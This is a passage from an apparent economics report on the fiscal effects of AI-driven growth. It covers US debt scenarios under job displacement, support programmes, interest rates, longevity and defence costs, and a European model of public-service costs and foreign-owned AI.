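| AI surge with full employment | – | 100.3 |
| AI surge with lower participation | $5,500 | 108 |
| AI surge with lower participation | $42,000 | 112 |

According to *AI could solve America's $39 trillion debt crisis* (Angelo, 2026), the lower amount is what the United States spends per unemployed worker and the higher amount is what it spends per retiree. The higher case therefore resembles early retirement for everyone AI displaces.

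Most of the added debt comes from people leaving work, not from the support they receive. Raising support from $5,500 to $42,000 adds about 4 points to the debt ratio. At that rate, the first $5,500 adds about 0.6 points. But the debt ratio in the $5,500 case is nearly 8 points higher than with full employment, so about 7 of those points must come from the smaller workforce, which produces less and pays less tax.

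Debt would still reach about 107% of GDP if the government gave displaced workers nothing. The headline on Angelo's article, that AI could solve the debt crisis "only if Washington abandons displaced workers", is therefore misleading. Helping people back into work could do more for the budget than refusing to support them.

Even in the most expensive case, debt is 6 points lower than it would be without the AI surge. By the same calculation, support would have to reach nearly $100,000 a year per displaced worker to cancel the benefit of growth by 2035.

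This comparison depends on the productivity surge happening. The 2.5% is the middle scenario in the survey of economists and AI experts, and the economists' overall median forecast for 2030 was only 2%, barely above 2025's 1.94%, according to Morningstar's *AI Isn’t the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect*. If productivity grew by 2% and AI still displaced as many people, debt could end up higher than without AI. Slower productivity growth would probably come with fewer job losses, but they might not fall proportionally.

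Accounts of Yale's results differ somewhat. Axios reports that the surge with full employment cuts the 2035 deficit from 6.2% of GDP to 3.7%, an improvement of 2.5 points. Gaudette and Moller put the improvement at 1.6 points, or 0.8 points if workers are displaced and receive some support. Other accounts put debt in the full-employment case closer to 105% of GDP. Job losses and support erase roughly half of the gain in both Axios' debt figures and Gaudette and Moller's deficit figures.

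### Job losses over thirty years

The third scenario in Dynan and colleagues runs to 2056 and adds job losses to the scenario in which the richest fifth of households receive all the gains. New jobs appear, but many displaced workers lack the skills for them. Call-centre staff might lose their jobs first, for example, and some kinds of lawyers later.

Within ten years, the unemployment rate is one percentage point higher than it would otherwise be and labour force participation is one point lower. All of the job losses occur in that first decade, but GDP is only 5% larger by the end of it, less than a third of the 16% gain reached after thirty years.

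Dynan and colleagues say that this would affect 3 million people at any given time, or 2% of the labour force, but their own assumptions imply almost 4.5 million. One percentage point of the unemployment rate is 1% of the labour force, or 1.7 million people, while one percentage point of the participation rate is 1% of all adults, or about 2.76 million people according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*.

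The debt ratio still falls by about 49 points, as in the scenario without job losses, because Dynan and colleagues assume that GDP does not change. They assume that people who keep their jobs make up the lost work, either by working longer hours or because AI makes them more skilled. The estimate also leaves out extra claims on existing benefits and the cost of any new support. Elmendorf told The Center Square, a news service, that faster growth can improve the budget "if no actions are taken to respond to the disruptions". He does not expect or recommend such inaction.

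Yale's two support levels give a rough idea of the missing cost. Paying 4.5 million people $5,500 each would cost $25 billion a year, less than 0.1% of GDP. Paying each of them what the government spends on a retiree would cost about $190 billion, or 0.6% of GDP. If the larger cost built up over the first decade and then kept pace with the economy, it would add about 15 percentage points to the debt ratio by 2056, nearly a third of the improvement.

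The lost work could matter almost as much. If nothing replaced it and GDP were 2% smaller as a result, the government would lose revenue worth about 0.35% of GDP every year, and debt would be roughly another 10 points higher. Growth would still improve the outlook, but by about half the headline figure.

### How long the losses last

American telephone companies replaced their operators with mechanical switches at different times in different cities. Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, used those differences to trace what happened to young women, who held many of the jobs. Although automation eliminated most operator jobs, later generations of young women were no less likely to work, because clerical and service jobs grew. But the women who were operators when the switches arrived were more likely, a decade later, to be in lower-paid occupations or to have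 stopped working.

A similar pattern followed the surge in Chinese imports that eliminated 1.5 million to 2 million US manufacturing jobs from 2000 to 2007. Research by Autor and others, which Dynan and colleagues cite, found that employment in the affected places generally recovered, but nearly all of the recovery came from new people entering those labour markets rather than from displaced workers finding new jobs.

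After an AI shock, tax revenue might recover while the government was still supporting many of the people who lost their jobs. High overall employment would not mean that the need for support had ended. AI would probably affect occupations across the country instead of a few factory towns, which makes local economic collapse less likely, but moving to a different occupation, such as from clerk to nurse, would be no easier.

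Other research that Dynan and colleagues review suggests that workers who lose their jobs to technology suffer larger long-term pay cuts than those who lose them for other reasons. Job loss can also damage health. Among men who had worked for the same employer for a long time, death rates rose sharply in the year after a layoff and were still higher two decades later. The effect on public health care budgets may be small, though. In Austria, factory closures raised spending on antidepressants, but total health care spending hardly changed.

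Many displaced workers find new jobs fairly quickly. The Bureau of Labor Statistics tracks people who lost a job they had held for at least three years, whether because of AI or another cause, such as a plant closure. Of those displaced between 2023 and 2025, 66.1% were working again in January 2026, 18.3% were looking for work and 15.7% had left the labour force.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Two-thirds of workers displaced from 2013 to 2015 were reemployed* (2016) shows that the share back in work was also 66% in January 2016, but only 56% in January 2012, when the economy was still recovering from the financial crisis. In January 2024, 74.5% of displaced workers aged 25 to 54 had found new work, compared with 55.3% of those aged 55 to 64, according to the Bureau. Support would therefore cost more per person if AI mostly displaced older workers.

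### What support programmes cost and achieve

Displaced workers would first draw on unemployment insurance. The rules vary by state, but it generally pays about half of a laid-off worker's former wage, up to a cap, for 26 weeks. The program already exists, and states don't have to work out whether AI caused a layoff. But 26 weeks may be too short for people whose whole occupation is shrinking, and the payments stop when they take a new job, even if it pays badly.

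Paying benefits for longer would cost more and could delay people's return to work, because people search harder for jobs as their benefits run out. The average benefit is about $5,000 a quarter, so a full year would cost about $20,000 per person. With support at that level, debt in Yale's model would be nearly 110% of GDP in 2035.

Wage insurance tops up the pay of displaced workers who take lower-paid jobs. Trade Adjustment Assistance, a federal programme for people who lost their jobs because of international trade, offered it to workers aged 50 and over. It paid half the difference between the old wage and the new one for up to two years. Someone who went from a $48,000 job to a $36,000 job would receive $6,000 a year. Congress let the programme lapse in 2022.

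In *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers*, Hyman, Kovak and Leive (2024) compared workers just old enough to qualify for wage insurance with workers just too young. Disability insurance also becomes easier to get at 50, which could distort the comparison, so they subtracted the difference in outcomes between the same two age groups at firms whose staff the government had refused to admit to the trade programme.

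Workers eligible for wage insurance were 8 to 17 percentage points more likely to have a job during the first two years, but the advantage had disappeared after four. Over those four years they earned about $18,000 more in total, a gain of roughly a quarter. The programme cost about $3,100 per eligible worker, including administration, and generated about $10,800 for federal and state governments through extra tax revenue and lower spending on unemployment benefits.

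This is good evidence that support can pay for itself, but the saving might be smaller with AI. Slightly more than half of it came from lower spending on unemployment benefits, which the trade programme could pay for two and a half years instead of 26 weeks. The extra tax revenue alone, about $5,000, would still have covered the cost. Scale is the greater difficulty, because a few thousand people who search harder fill vacancies sooner, but if millions do so while AI reduces the number of vacancies, many will take jobs that others would have filled, and the government will save much less. Hyman and colleagues warn that their calculation applies to a small programme.

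Retraining has a mixed record. The best results come from programmes that screen applicants and train them for occupations where local employers are hiring. According to research cited by Dynan and colleagues, these programmes produce substantial and lasting gains in earnings. The training and other help in the trade programme also raised earnings over the following decade, though the effect faded towards the end.

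The Center Square reports that Congress gave the trade programme $633.6 million in fiscal 2021, when it served 107,454 workers. That is about $5,900 each. Serving 4.5 million people at the same cost per person would take about $27 billion a year, less than 0.1% of GDP. Elmendorf would prioritise training and job placement and open them to anyone who loses a job, because attempts to determine why someone was laid off rarely succeed. Universal payments such as a basic income would cost far more, since they also go to people who have jobs.

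In the Forecasting Research Institute survey, 71.8% of economists supported retraining. If AI progress is rapid, the economists surveyed expect labour force participation to fall from 62.6% in 2025 to 59.1% in 2030, and retraining to add back one percentage point, less than a third of the fall. They gave the policy only a 10% chance of becoming law.

Waiting for clear evidence of job losses would make the timing problem worse. Much of the policy debate about Chinese imports began only after the damage was entrenched. Dynan and colleagues suggest that Congress could pass a version of the trade programme now that would start automatically if unemployment stayed above a set level.

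### Will displaced workers find new jobs?

The opposing view is that most people will move to new jobs and that existing programmes can support them in the meantime. Productivity grew quickly in the 1960s and late 1990s, and employment stayed high. If AI spreads gradually, some workers in shrinking occupations will retire and young people will choose other careers, so companies will need fewer layoffs. Spending on unemployment benefits would then rise for a while and fall without any new law.

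Research by Manning and Aguirre, which Dynan and colleagues cite, partly supports this view. Workers in the occupations most exposed to AI tend to be better placed than others to change jobs. But millions of exposed workers, many of them in clerical and administrative roles, would struggle to do so.

The measures in this table would be more informative than the unemployment rate, which cannot settle the disagreement because it leaves out people who have stopped looking for work and rises in any recession.

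| Measure | If workers are moving to new jobs | If displacement lasts | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-serving displaced workers back in work | Stays near two-thirds | Falls well below that without a recession | 66.1% in January 2026 |
| Labour force participation | Falls only as the population ages | Falls faster | 62.6% in 2025 |
| Hiring of young people in exposed jobs | Similar whether or not a company uses AI | Falls most at companies that use AI | No strong link in Denmark in 2025 |
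| Wages in exposed sectors | Keep up with other wages | Fall behind | No fall by early 2026 |

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), the full paper on the survey, reviews the research available in March 2026. In the most worrying result, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to other workers. Humlum and Vestergaard found a similar decline in Denmark, but it was not closely linked to whether employers had adopted AI, so something else may have caused it. Other research found that the overall mix of occupations had hardly changed. Wages in highly exposed sectors had not fallen, although employment there had lagged behind the rest of the economy since late 2022.

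Official figures from early 2026 also showed no sign of mass displacement. The unemployment rate was 4.3% in January, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026). Job growth averaged only 15,000 a month in 2025, but slow growth in the number of people looking for work could explain part of that weakness. These studies and figures all predate the more capable AI systems of autumn 2026.

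If AI mainly stops companies from hiring young people, existing programmes will miss many of the people it harms. Someone who has never had a job usually cannot claim unemployment insurance, and has no previous wage for wage insurance to protect. The government would spend little on them at first, but it would lose the tax they would have paid, and Yale estimates that this loss is far larger than the cost of basic support.

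## Interest rates, longer lives and defence spending

Job losses and lightly taxed profits could offset part of an AI boom's benefit to the budget. Higher interest rates, longer retirements and an arms race could offset more of it. Ben Harris, Neil Mehrotra and William Overcash estimated the combined effect of all five in *Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US?*, the July 2026 Brookings Institution working paper that partly supports Elon Musk's optimism.

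### The Brookings model

Harris, Mehrotra and Overcash modelled the economy and the federal budget over the ten years to 2036 in four scenarios. The first is a broad rise in productivity, like those that followed earlier technologies. The second is a disruption of the labour market, the third centres on health, and the fourth combines the other three.

The broad rise in productivity cuts the annual deficit from roughly 6% of GDP to 2%. The paper also gives the improvement as about 5 percentage points by 2036, which Bove (2026) puts at $2.2 trillion in *AI's $2.2 trillion deficit fix is already half fake, economists say*. The two figures are consistent because the deficit is roughly 6% today and CBO expects it to reach 6.7% by 2036.

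Only a very large boom could do this. Even if programme spending did not rise at all in response to growth, and interest rates stayed as CBO projects, GDP in 2036 would have to be about 20% larger than in CBO's baseline for the deficit to fall to 2% of GDP. That would take real growth of more than 3.6% a year, twice what CBO expects. One extra percentage point of productivity growth, the boost that Riedl considered in Reason, would bring in well under half of the $2.2 trillion. The growth rate affects the deficit far more than any other variable in the Brookings model, so the headline result depends mostly on the assumed size of the boom.

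The five offsets then cancel between half and two-thirds of the gain, leaving a deficit of roughly 4% to 5% of GDP. The paper concludes that AI is unlikely to close the fiscal gap by itself. But a government can stabilise its debt ratio without closing the deficit. With debt near 100% of GDP, a deficit of 5% of GDP keeps the ratio steady if the economy grows by about 5.3% a year, or 3.3% after inflation. A boom large enough to produce the headline result would probably bring that much growth while it lasted.

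The middle column of the next table shows the sizes Bove reports from the paper. The last column converts them roughly into shares of CBO's projected GDP for 2036.

| Offset | Effect by 2036 | Approximate cost in 2036, % of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Longer lives | 3 million more people of retirement age | 0.5 |
| Higher interest rates | $60 billion more in debt service | 0.1 |
| Defence | Over $350 billion in total over ten years | 0.1 |
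| Lost jobs, income support and the shift to capital | 6 million fewer workers | 1.7 to 2.5 |

The cost of longer lives is based on a per-retiree estimate from earlier work by two of the same economists. The bottom row is the total minus the other three. On these figures, changes in work and in who receives the income account for roughly three-quarters of the lost gain. The other offsets are small over ten years, although the figure for interest looks too low and the cost of longer lives would keep growing after 2036.

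### How a boom raises borrowing costs

An AI boom pushes up interest rates because it encourages companies to borrow more and households to save less. Dynan and colleagues point out that households may start spending more before their pay rises if expectations of AI profits have pushed up the value of their shares. Companies need money for data centres, chips and power. Brookings' *Financing the AI buildout* (2026) estimates that data centres could require investment worth 3.6% of GDP a year through 2032, with companies borrowing more and more of the money.

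Companies, home buyers and the Treasury then compete for a limited supply of savings, and interest rates rise until some companies and home buyers decide not to borrow. The Treasury keeps borrowing because it has to cover the deficit. Economists call this increase in rates a rise in the neutral rate, the interest rate that neither speeds up nor slows down the economy.

Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, used the Federal Reserve's main economic model to estimate what the US economy would look like without the boom. He found that building data centres has raised GDP by only about 0.3%, because most of the spending goes on imports. Adding the rise in share prices, which makes shareholders spend more, brings the effect to about 0.6%. The economy was already close to full employment, with inflation above the Federal Reserve's target, so the central bank has to keep interest rates higher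 to contain the extra demand. Furman notes that if the building stopped and the share gains vanished, the pressure on interest rates would ease, but the extra growth would also disappear.

So far, AI has added more to demand than to productivity. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), by Federal Reserve economists, finds that AI's effect on productivity across the economy still appears small and that the recent pickup in productivity probably has older causes. The economists did most of their analysis in June, and Furman sees faint signs of a gain since then. Even so, AI may raise the government's interest costs several years before it brings in much extra revenue.

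Higher market rates raise a government's interest costs gradually. Suppose a government owes $1,000 billion in five-year bonds that pay 3%, and a fifth of them fall due each year. Its annual interest bill is $30 billion. If the market rate rises to 4%, the government replaces $200 billion of old bonds at the new rate in the first year, and the bill rises to $32 billion. It then rises by another $2 billion each year until it reaches $40 billion in the fifth. A government with longer-term bonds has more time before it pays the full cost.

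How much rates would rise is uncertain. Faster American growth might attract foreign savings, which would hold rates down, while continuing investment in computing and energy would push them up. CBO assumes that rates rise by about as much as TFP growth. In Dynan and colleagues' first scenario, that rise lowers the debt reduction after thirty years by 12 points, to 39. If rates rose by twice as much, the reduction would shrink to roughly 27 points, about half of what it would be if rates did not rise.

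In this scenario, faster growth shrinks existing debt relative to GDP mainly in the years before the old bonds fall due. GDP grows about half a percentage point faster each year, but interest rates also end up about half a point higher. Once the government has refinanced all its bonds at the higher rates, the two changes nearly cancel in the debt formula.

By this standard, $60 billion is a low estimate of the interest cost. Federal debt will be around $50 trillion in 2036, so $60 billion amounts to an increase of little more than 0.1 percentage points in the average interest rate. Under CBO's assumption, a boom that added a full point to TFP growth would eventually cost about $500 billion a year in extra interest. The Brookings model treats higher interest rates as a normal effect of any productivity boom, so the $60 billion may cover only the additional rise specific to AI, which would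 explain part of the difference. Of the three offsets, higher interest costs have the strongest theoretical support, and the doubt is mostly about their size.

### What the 2026 rise in bond yields means

Government bond yields rose sharply in 2026, and by October the ten-year Treasury yield was above 5%. Scott Bessent told the G20 finance ministers' meeting that "this is a growth story", according to Axios' *What higher interest rates are telling us*. He pointed out that investors' inflation expectations were flat or falling. Valdis Dombrovskis, a member of the European Commission, instead concluded from the sell-off that governments need to get their deficits under control.

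The reason for higher yields matters for the budget. With debt at 100% of GDP, a lasting rise of one percentage point in yields eventually costs the government 1% of GDP a year. If investors are demanding more because they expect growth to be a point faster, and they are right, the larger economy offsets that cost. If they are demanding more because they worry about the debt, there is no such offset, and the government would have to find another 1% of GDP a year on top of the 2.33% that Auerbach and Gale say it needs to keep the debt ratio near its present level.

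Bessent's evidence rules out fear of inflation as the main cause, but it does not distinguish growth from fiscal risk, because both would raise the yield that investors want after inflation. Yields also rose in other countries. Japan's ten-year yield reached 3% for the first time in three decades, which is hard to explain by American growth alone. Bessent attributed part of that rise to Japan's escape from a long period of falling prices, and acknowledged that the causes of any single market move are "very difficult to deconstruct". Heavy American borrowing for data centres can also raise yields elsewhere, because capital moves between countries.

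Furman's simulation partly supports Bessent, since the AI boom does push rates up. But rates rise because of spending on AI and because shareholders feel richer, and neither guarantees the productivity growth that would help pay for higher interest. Growth and federal debt are probably both pushing yields up, which is consistent with CBO's forecast, but nobody can yet measure how much each contributes. Joe Lavorgna, a former Treasury official, told Axios that better public finances require faster growth, but he left open whether growth would be enough.

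### Longer lives and cheaper care

Better medicine can both save the government money and cost it money, and a budget forecast has to include both effects. *The Fiscal Frontier* (Harris, Mehrotra and So, 2025) cites research estimating that diagnostic errors kill 371,000 Americans a year and permanently disable another 424,000. If AI prevents a disability, public health programmes usually save money, because disabled people's medical costs are about 2.5 times as high as other people's. If it prevents the death of a 75-year-old, the government pays for more years of Social Security and Medicare.

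In the first version of the paper, published a few months earlier, Harris, Mehrotra and So (2024) estimated that AI could make the annual deficit between 1% of GDP larger and 1.5% smaller by 2044. They included longer lives, changes in the price and use of health care, and a general rise in productivity, but not any effect of AI on interest rates. In the 2025 revision, they dropped the rise in productivity to focus on Social Security and Medicare, and the range became 1.6% larger to 0.8% smaller. The two ends moved towards larger deficits by 0.6 and 0.7 points, which is probably about what the productivity gain had contributed.

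In the 2026 paper, by contrast, productivity reduces the deficit by nearly 5 points in half the time. Two of the three economists worked on both papers, so the gap shows how much these estimates depend on the boom researchers choose to model.

The Social Security Trustees assumed in 2023 that the death rate at each age would fall by 0.74% a year. In the revised version, Harris and colleagues assumed a fall of 2% or 3% instead and calculated how many more people would be alive at 65 and over. They then changed how fast Medicare's prices and patients' use of care grow. The table shows the four scenarios, with the Medicare changes in percentage points of annual growth.

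| Scenario | Yearly fall in death rates | Use of care per person | Price of care | Change in 2044 deficit, % of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer lives only | 2% | No change | No change | +0.9 |
| Modestly better care | 2% | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.3 |
| Much better care, fewer treatments | 3% | −1 | −1 | −0.8 |
| Much better care, more treatments | 3% | +1 | −1 | +1.6 |

The number of Americans aged 65 and over reaches 73.2 million in 2044 under the Trustees' assumption, 78.4 million if death rates fall by 2% a year and 82.4 million if they fall by 3%. In the bottom row, cheaper care offsets heavier use, so spending per patient hardly changes. Almost all of the extra 1.6% of GDP therefore goes to supporting 9.2 million more older people, at about 0.17% of GDP per million. At a similar rate, supporting the 3 million extra people in the 2026 model costs about 0.5% of GDP in 2036.

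How much care people use affects the deficit even more than how long they live. The last two scenarios have the same death rates and prices, but their deficits differ by 2.4% of GDP because people use less care each year in one and more in the other.

Past experience suggests that AI could either lower or raise health spending. One automated system for detecting diabetic eye disease cut the cost of screening by 23% without missing more cases. But new treatments also make it possible to treat more people, and a review of the research attributed an average of 35% of the growth in health spending to technological change. Harris and colleagues call their assumptions about the price and use of health care "highly speculative" and say that even the direction of the effect is unknown.

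The savings in the two optimistic scenarios would be hard to achieve. The Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law, slowed growth in Medicare prices by about 0.6 percentage points a year between 2010 and 2018. Prices rose 14.2% over that period, rather than the 19.4% they would have risen without the law. The scenario with modestly better care requires nearly as large a slowdown in prices for two decades, plus an equal slowdown in the use of care. It also requires hospitals and drug companies to pass their savings on to Medicare.

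The assumptions about death rates are bold too. Harris and colleagues defend them by pointing to Japan, where death rates fell by about 6% a year from 1948 to 1958. But Japan was recovering from war, and much of the improvement came from better food, health education and regular check-ups. The United States would have to make its gains mostly against the diseases of old age. Bove mentions an algorithm for spotting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, that was associated with a 17% fall in deaths, but a single hospital tool has only a small effect on the national death rate.

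The 2036 figure is especially doubtful because of its timing. The revised paper finds that if death rates fell by 3% a year from 2023, there would be only 2.6 million more older people by 2034. For the increase to reach 3 million by 2036, death rates would probably have to fall slightly faster than that from now on, or more than four times as fast as the Trustees assumed. AI may discover new drugs quickly, but companies still have to test them in patients and doctors have to start using them.

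The cost becomes larger and more likely over a longer period. In the scenario with longer lives only, the deficit is higher by 0.2% of GDP after ten years and by 0.9% after twenty. It would rise further after that, because each year's fall in death rates adds to the last.

People who stay healthy for longer might also retire later and pay more tax. The 2024 version raises this possibility, but the revised estimates leave it out by holding the tax base constant. They also leave out the taxes that younger people would pay if better medicine saved their lives. The estimates therefore probably overstate the cost of longer lives, and a government could avoid much of that cost by raising the retirement age as people lived longer.

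### An AI arms race

If other countries use AI to build better weapons, the United States may spend more to keep its lead. In the Brookings model, this extra spending totals more than $350 billion over ten years, or roughly 0.1% of GDP a year.

Higher defence spending is the most speculative of the three offsets, because it depends on what rival governments do and how Congress responds. AI might also make some military work cheaper, such as maintenance or the analysis of satellite images. Some of the increase might happen even without an arms race, because Congress might let defence spending grow in line with GDP during a boom, as it has on average for three decades. Forecasts that already include this growth should not count it again as a cost of AI.

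The cost could also be far higher than in the model. If Congress raised defence spending by 1% of GDP, the increase would cost about $460 billion in 2036 alone, more than the model includes for the whole decade.

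## Public services and foreign-owned AI in Europe

Faster growth from AI helps the US federal budget mainly because spending grows more slowly than the economy. Spending may be harder to hold back in Europe, where taxes pay for most schools, hospitals and social care, which need a lot of staff. European countries also buy much of their AI from American companies, so some of the profit may not be taxed in Europe.

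### A school and a factory

Suppose a factory worker makes 100 chairs a day, a teacher teaches 25 pupils, and both earn €200 a day. A chair costs €2 in wages. A day's lessons cost €8 per pupil, as much as four chairs. New machines then let the factory worker make 200 chairs a day, and competition for workers doubles the wage to €400. A chair still costs €2 in wages. But the school also has to pay €400, or its teachers will leave for the factory. A day's lessons now cost €16 per pupil, or eight chairs, although the lessons haven't changed.

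In 1967 William Baumol predicted that city budgets would keep rising because schools and hospitals had little scope to become more productive. Economists call this problem Baumol's cost disease.

The country in the example can still afford its schools, because teachers make up the same share of the workforce as before and a tax on wages brings in twice as much money. Funding public services becomes difficult if people want them to improve as fast as the rest of the economy grows, but tax revenue grows more slowly.

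### How the European model works

Bastani, Graetz and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure*, modelled this problem for the 27 countries of the European Union. They start from a budget identity:

*primary deficit = public services − labour tax − capital tax − consumption tax − everything else*

Each item is a share of value added, which is GDP before taxes on products such as VAT and is about a tenth smaller than GDP. The identity adds a consumption tax and the cost of services to the two-rate revenue formula. "Everything else" means other taxes minus other spending, including pensions. The economists assume it stays a constant share of value added, and this assumption matters a great deal.

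The model economy has two sectors. The public-service sector consists of public administration, defence, education, health and social work, and the market sector consists of all other industries. Each sector has to complete many tasks, some of which machines can do, and AI increases the number that they can do. In a hospital, for example, software might take over writing appointment letters while nurses still wash patients.

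Workers received 46% of value added in the market sector in 2023 and 78% in public services. In the model, machines therefore already do 54% of market tasks but only 22% of public-service tasks. When a machine takes over a task, it initially saves 20% of the cost. Companies can rent as much capital as they want at the world price, but the number of workers is fixed, so companies that expand bid up wages. Public services have to pay the higher wages too, and wages are a larger part of their costs.

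Bastani and colleagues compare two ways a government could respond. It could keep services fixed, with the same number of school places, treatments and hours of care, or it could provide as much as households would choose if they paid the cost themselves. For the second case, they use estimates from 17 European countries. If services become 1% more expensive relative to other goods, households want about 0.67% less of them relative to other consumption, so spending on services rises slightly relative to other spending.

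### What happens to the deficit

In the benchmark scenario, machines take over another 5% of all market tasks and 2.5% of all public-service tasks. The 5% is about as large as the fall in the labour share at companies worldwide between 1975 and 2012. The EU's average tax rates stay at 37% on labour income and 19.6% on capital income.

The table applies the model to an economy that starts with value added of €1,000 billion. Revenue includes only the three taxes in the identity.

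| € billion | Before AI | Services follow demand | Services stay fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value added | 1,000 | 1,126 | 1,143 |
| Labour income | 519 | 533 | 533 |
| Capital income | 481 | 593 | 610 |
| Tax revenue | 446 | 493 | 504 |
| Cost of public services | 183 | 207 | 186 |
| Tax revenue, % of value added | 44.6 | 43.8 | 44.1 |
| Public services, % of value added | 18.3 | 18.4 | 16.2 |

If services follow demand, real output grows by 12%, but the primary deficit widens by 0.87% of value added. Revenue rises by €47 billion but would have to rise by €56 billion to keep pace with the economy. Almost all of the deterioration, 0.79 percentage points, comes from the shift towards lightly taxed capital income.

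The Baumol effect adds less than 0.1 points. Most of the gain from automation goes to capital, whose income rises by 23%, while wages rise by 2.8%. Public services therefore become only 1.5% more expensive relative to market goods. The government spends more on them mainly because it provides 11.3% more of them.

If public services stay fixed, the deficit improves by 1.54% of value added. Revenue still falls as a share of the economy, but the cost of services falls more. Households then consume 17% more private goods and no more public services, a gap that voters might not accept.

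The break-even point lies between these two cases. Public services can grow by 7.3% without worsening the deficit, compared with the 11.3% that households want. AI-driven growth would pay for existing services and almost two-thirds of the desired improvement at today's tax rates. Bastani and colleagues do not predict what governments would choose. Households might also pay for some of the extra services themselves, for example by hiring private tutors.

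The 0.87% is equivalent to about 0.8% of GDP, two-thirds of the increase in age-related public spending that the European Commission expects between 2022 and 2070. The model doesn't specify how long the change would take, so it could take five years or thirty. If it took ten, AI would add about 1.2 percentage points a year to growth.

Automating public services faster doesn't reduce the deficit if the government provides more services as demand rises. The deficit worsens by 0.83% of value added with no automation in public services, and by 0.92% if they automate as fast as the market sector. Automation makes care cheaper, but the government then provides more of it, and the extra income goes to capital. If the government instead keeps the level of services fixed, the budget improves by 1.29% of value added without this automation and by 1.78% with it.

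### Why countries differ

In all 27 countries, the deficit grows if public services follow demand and shrinks if they stay fixed. The size of the change depends mostly on the gap between the tax rates on labour and capital. The table shows selected countries in the benchmark scenario, with a plus sign for a larger deficit.

| Country | Tax gap, percentage points | Services follow demand, % of value added | Services stay fixed, % of value added |
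|---|---|---|---|
| Slovakia | 29 | +1.4 | −1.0 |
| Greece | 28 | +1.4 | −1.8 |
| Italy | 24 | +1.2 | −1.3 |
| Sweden | 23 | +1.1 | −1.7 |
| Germany | 18 | +0.9 | −1.3 |
| France | 12 | +0.6 | −1.9 |
| Netherlands | 7 | +0.4 | −2.5 |

France and Italy both have high debt, but a shift in income from labour to capital would cost France about half as much as Italy because France's tax rates on the two are closer together. A country with a small gap between these rates also keeps more of the gain from AI-driven growth if it holds public services fixed.

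The ranking is less reliable than the overall pattern. Bastani and colleagues count all self-employment income as capital income, although much of it is pay for people's own work. When they count two-thirds of it as labour income, Greece drops from second place to twenty-third.

They also use the same amount of automation for every country, though the amount will probably differ. Fewer companies adopt AI in Italy than in Britain, and the sectors that could benefit are smaller, according to OECD research reported by Reuters. Less automation would mean a smaller shift away from wages, but also less growth to pay for existing services.

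### Pensions and AI that helps workers

The headline result depends heavily on how fast pensions and other cash benefits grow. These benefits cost 17.6% of value added in 2023, and Bastani and colleagues assume that they grow as fast as the economy. If they rose only with prices, they would fall by about 2 points as a share of value added, and the deficit would shrink by more than 1 point instead of growing by 0.87 points. If they rose with wages, they would fall by about 1.5 points, and the deficit would shrink by roughly 0.6 points.

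Tying benefits to wages may be politically easier, because pensioners would keep pace with workers even as both fell behind owners of capital. But this estimate leaves out changes in the number of pensioners, how governments set new pensions, and the income tax governments would lose by paying less in benefits. Read cautiously, the model implies that AI growth could still help a European budget in which services follow demand, but only if cash benefits grow more slowly than the economy.

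The result also changes if AI helps workers instead of replacing them. If AI makes engineers in private companies more productive, wages rise across the economy and public services become more expensive. The deficit then worsens if provision follows demand, even though labour's share of income within each sector does not fall. If AI instead helps teachers prepare lessons or doctors make diagnoses, services become cheaper and the deficit improves. Helping public employees therefore improves the budget whether provision follows demand or stays fixed, whereas replacing them improves it only if the government limits how much more it provides.

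Bastani and colleagues also tested what happens if companies cannot get extra capital, which may be closer to the short run. Wages then fall by 9% to 10% because displaced workers compete for the remaining jobs, and output grows by only 0.6%. The deficit worsens by 0.47% of value added if public services follow demand and improves by 0.34% if they stay fixed. Europe could therefore lose revenue before output grows much.

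Several omissions make the model too optimistic. In the model, everyone who loses a job immediately finds another, so unemployment never reduces tax revenue or raises benefit spending. Demand for services in the model grows only in proportion to income, although richer countries tend to spend a larger share of their income on health. If all of Europe automated at once, the cost of capital might also rise, and output would then grow less than in the model.

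The model is too pessimistic in other ways. A progressive income tax would bring in more as wages rose, and governments might tax exceptional AI profits more heavily than ordinary capital income. The model also leaves out debt and the interest on it. With debt at 100% of GDP, growth of 12% would lower the ratio to about 89%. If the interest rate then equalled the growth rate, the larger primary deficit would cancel this reduction in about fourteen years.

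### When the owners of AI live abroad

The discussion so far has assumed that the owners of AI capital live in the country that uses it. Suppose instead that a European online shop replaces customer-service staff who cost €1 million a year with an American AI service that costs €800,000. At the EU's average rate, the government collected €370,000 in labour tax on the staff's wages, and it now collects about €39,000 in capital tax on the shop's €200,000 saving. The staff will pay tax again when they find new jobs, but the government may collect nothing on the €800,000 that goes abroad.

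Bastani and colleagues examined a case in which foreign investors finance all the capital that automation adds, so they own about a fifth of all capital. The table shows the change in the deficit as a percentage of value added.

| Ownership and taxation of the new capital | Services follow demand | Services stay fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Residents own it | +0.9 | −1.5 |
| Foreigners own it and pay tax where they use it | +0.8 | +0.2 |
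| Foreigners own it and pay tax only at home | +2.9 | +2.9 |

When the AI is foreign-owned, the deficit worsens even if public services stay fixed. Foreign owners spend their profits elsewhere, so the country that uses the AI loses consumption tax and may also lose the tax on those profits. In the bottom row, residents gain only through slightly higher wages, so they want hardly any extra public services, and it makes little difference which rule the government follows.

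The 2.9% figure overstates the danger because it assumes that pensions and the rest of the budget grow as fast as all domestic output, including the part foreigners own. In the €1,000 billion economy with fixed services, the government would still have about €5 billion more than before to spend on everything else. If that spending grew only as fast as residents' incomes, the deficit would hardly change. Foreign ownership would mostly deprive Europe of the budget gain from growth, without making existing commitments harder to pay for.

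### Profit shifting and the global minimum tax

Where a company pays tax often depends on where it records its profit. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) explain in *Position* that AI companies can transfer their software and other intangible assets to a subsidiary in a low-tax country. Suppose an AI company earns €100 million in France, and its French branch pays €90 million to such a subsidiary for the right to use the model. If the branch has no other costs, France can tax only the remaining €10 million.

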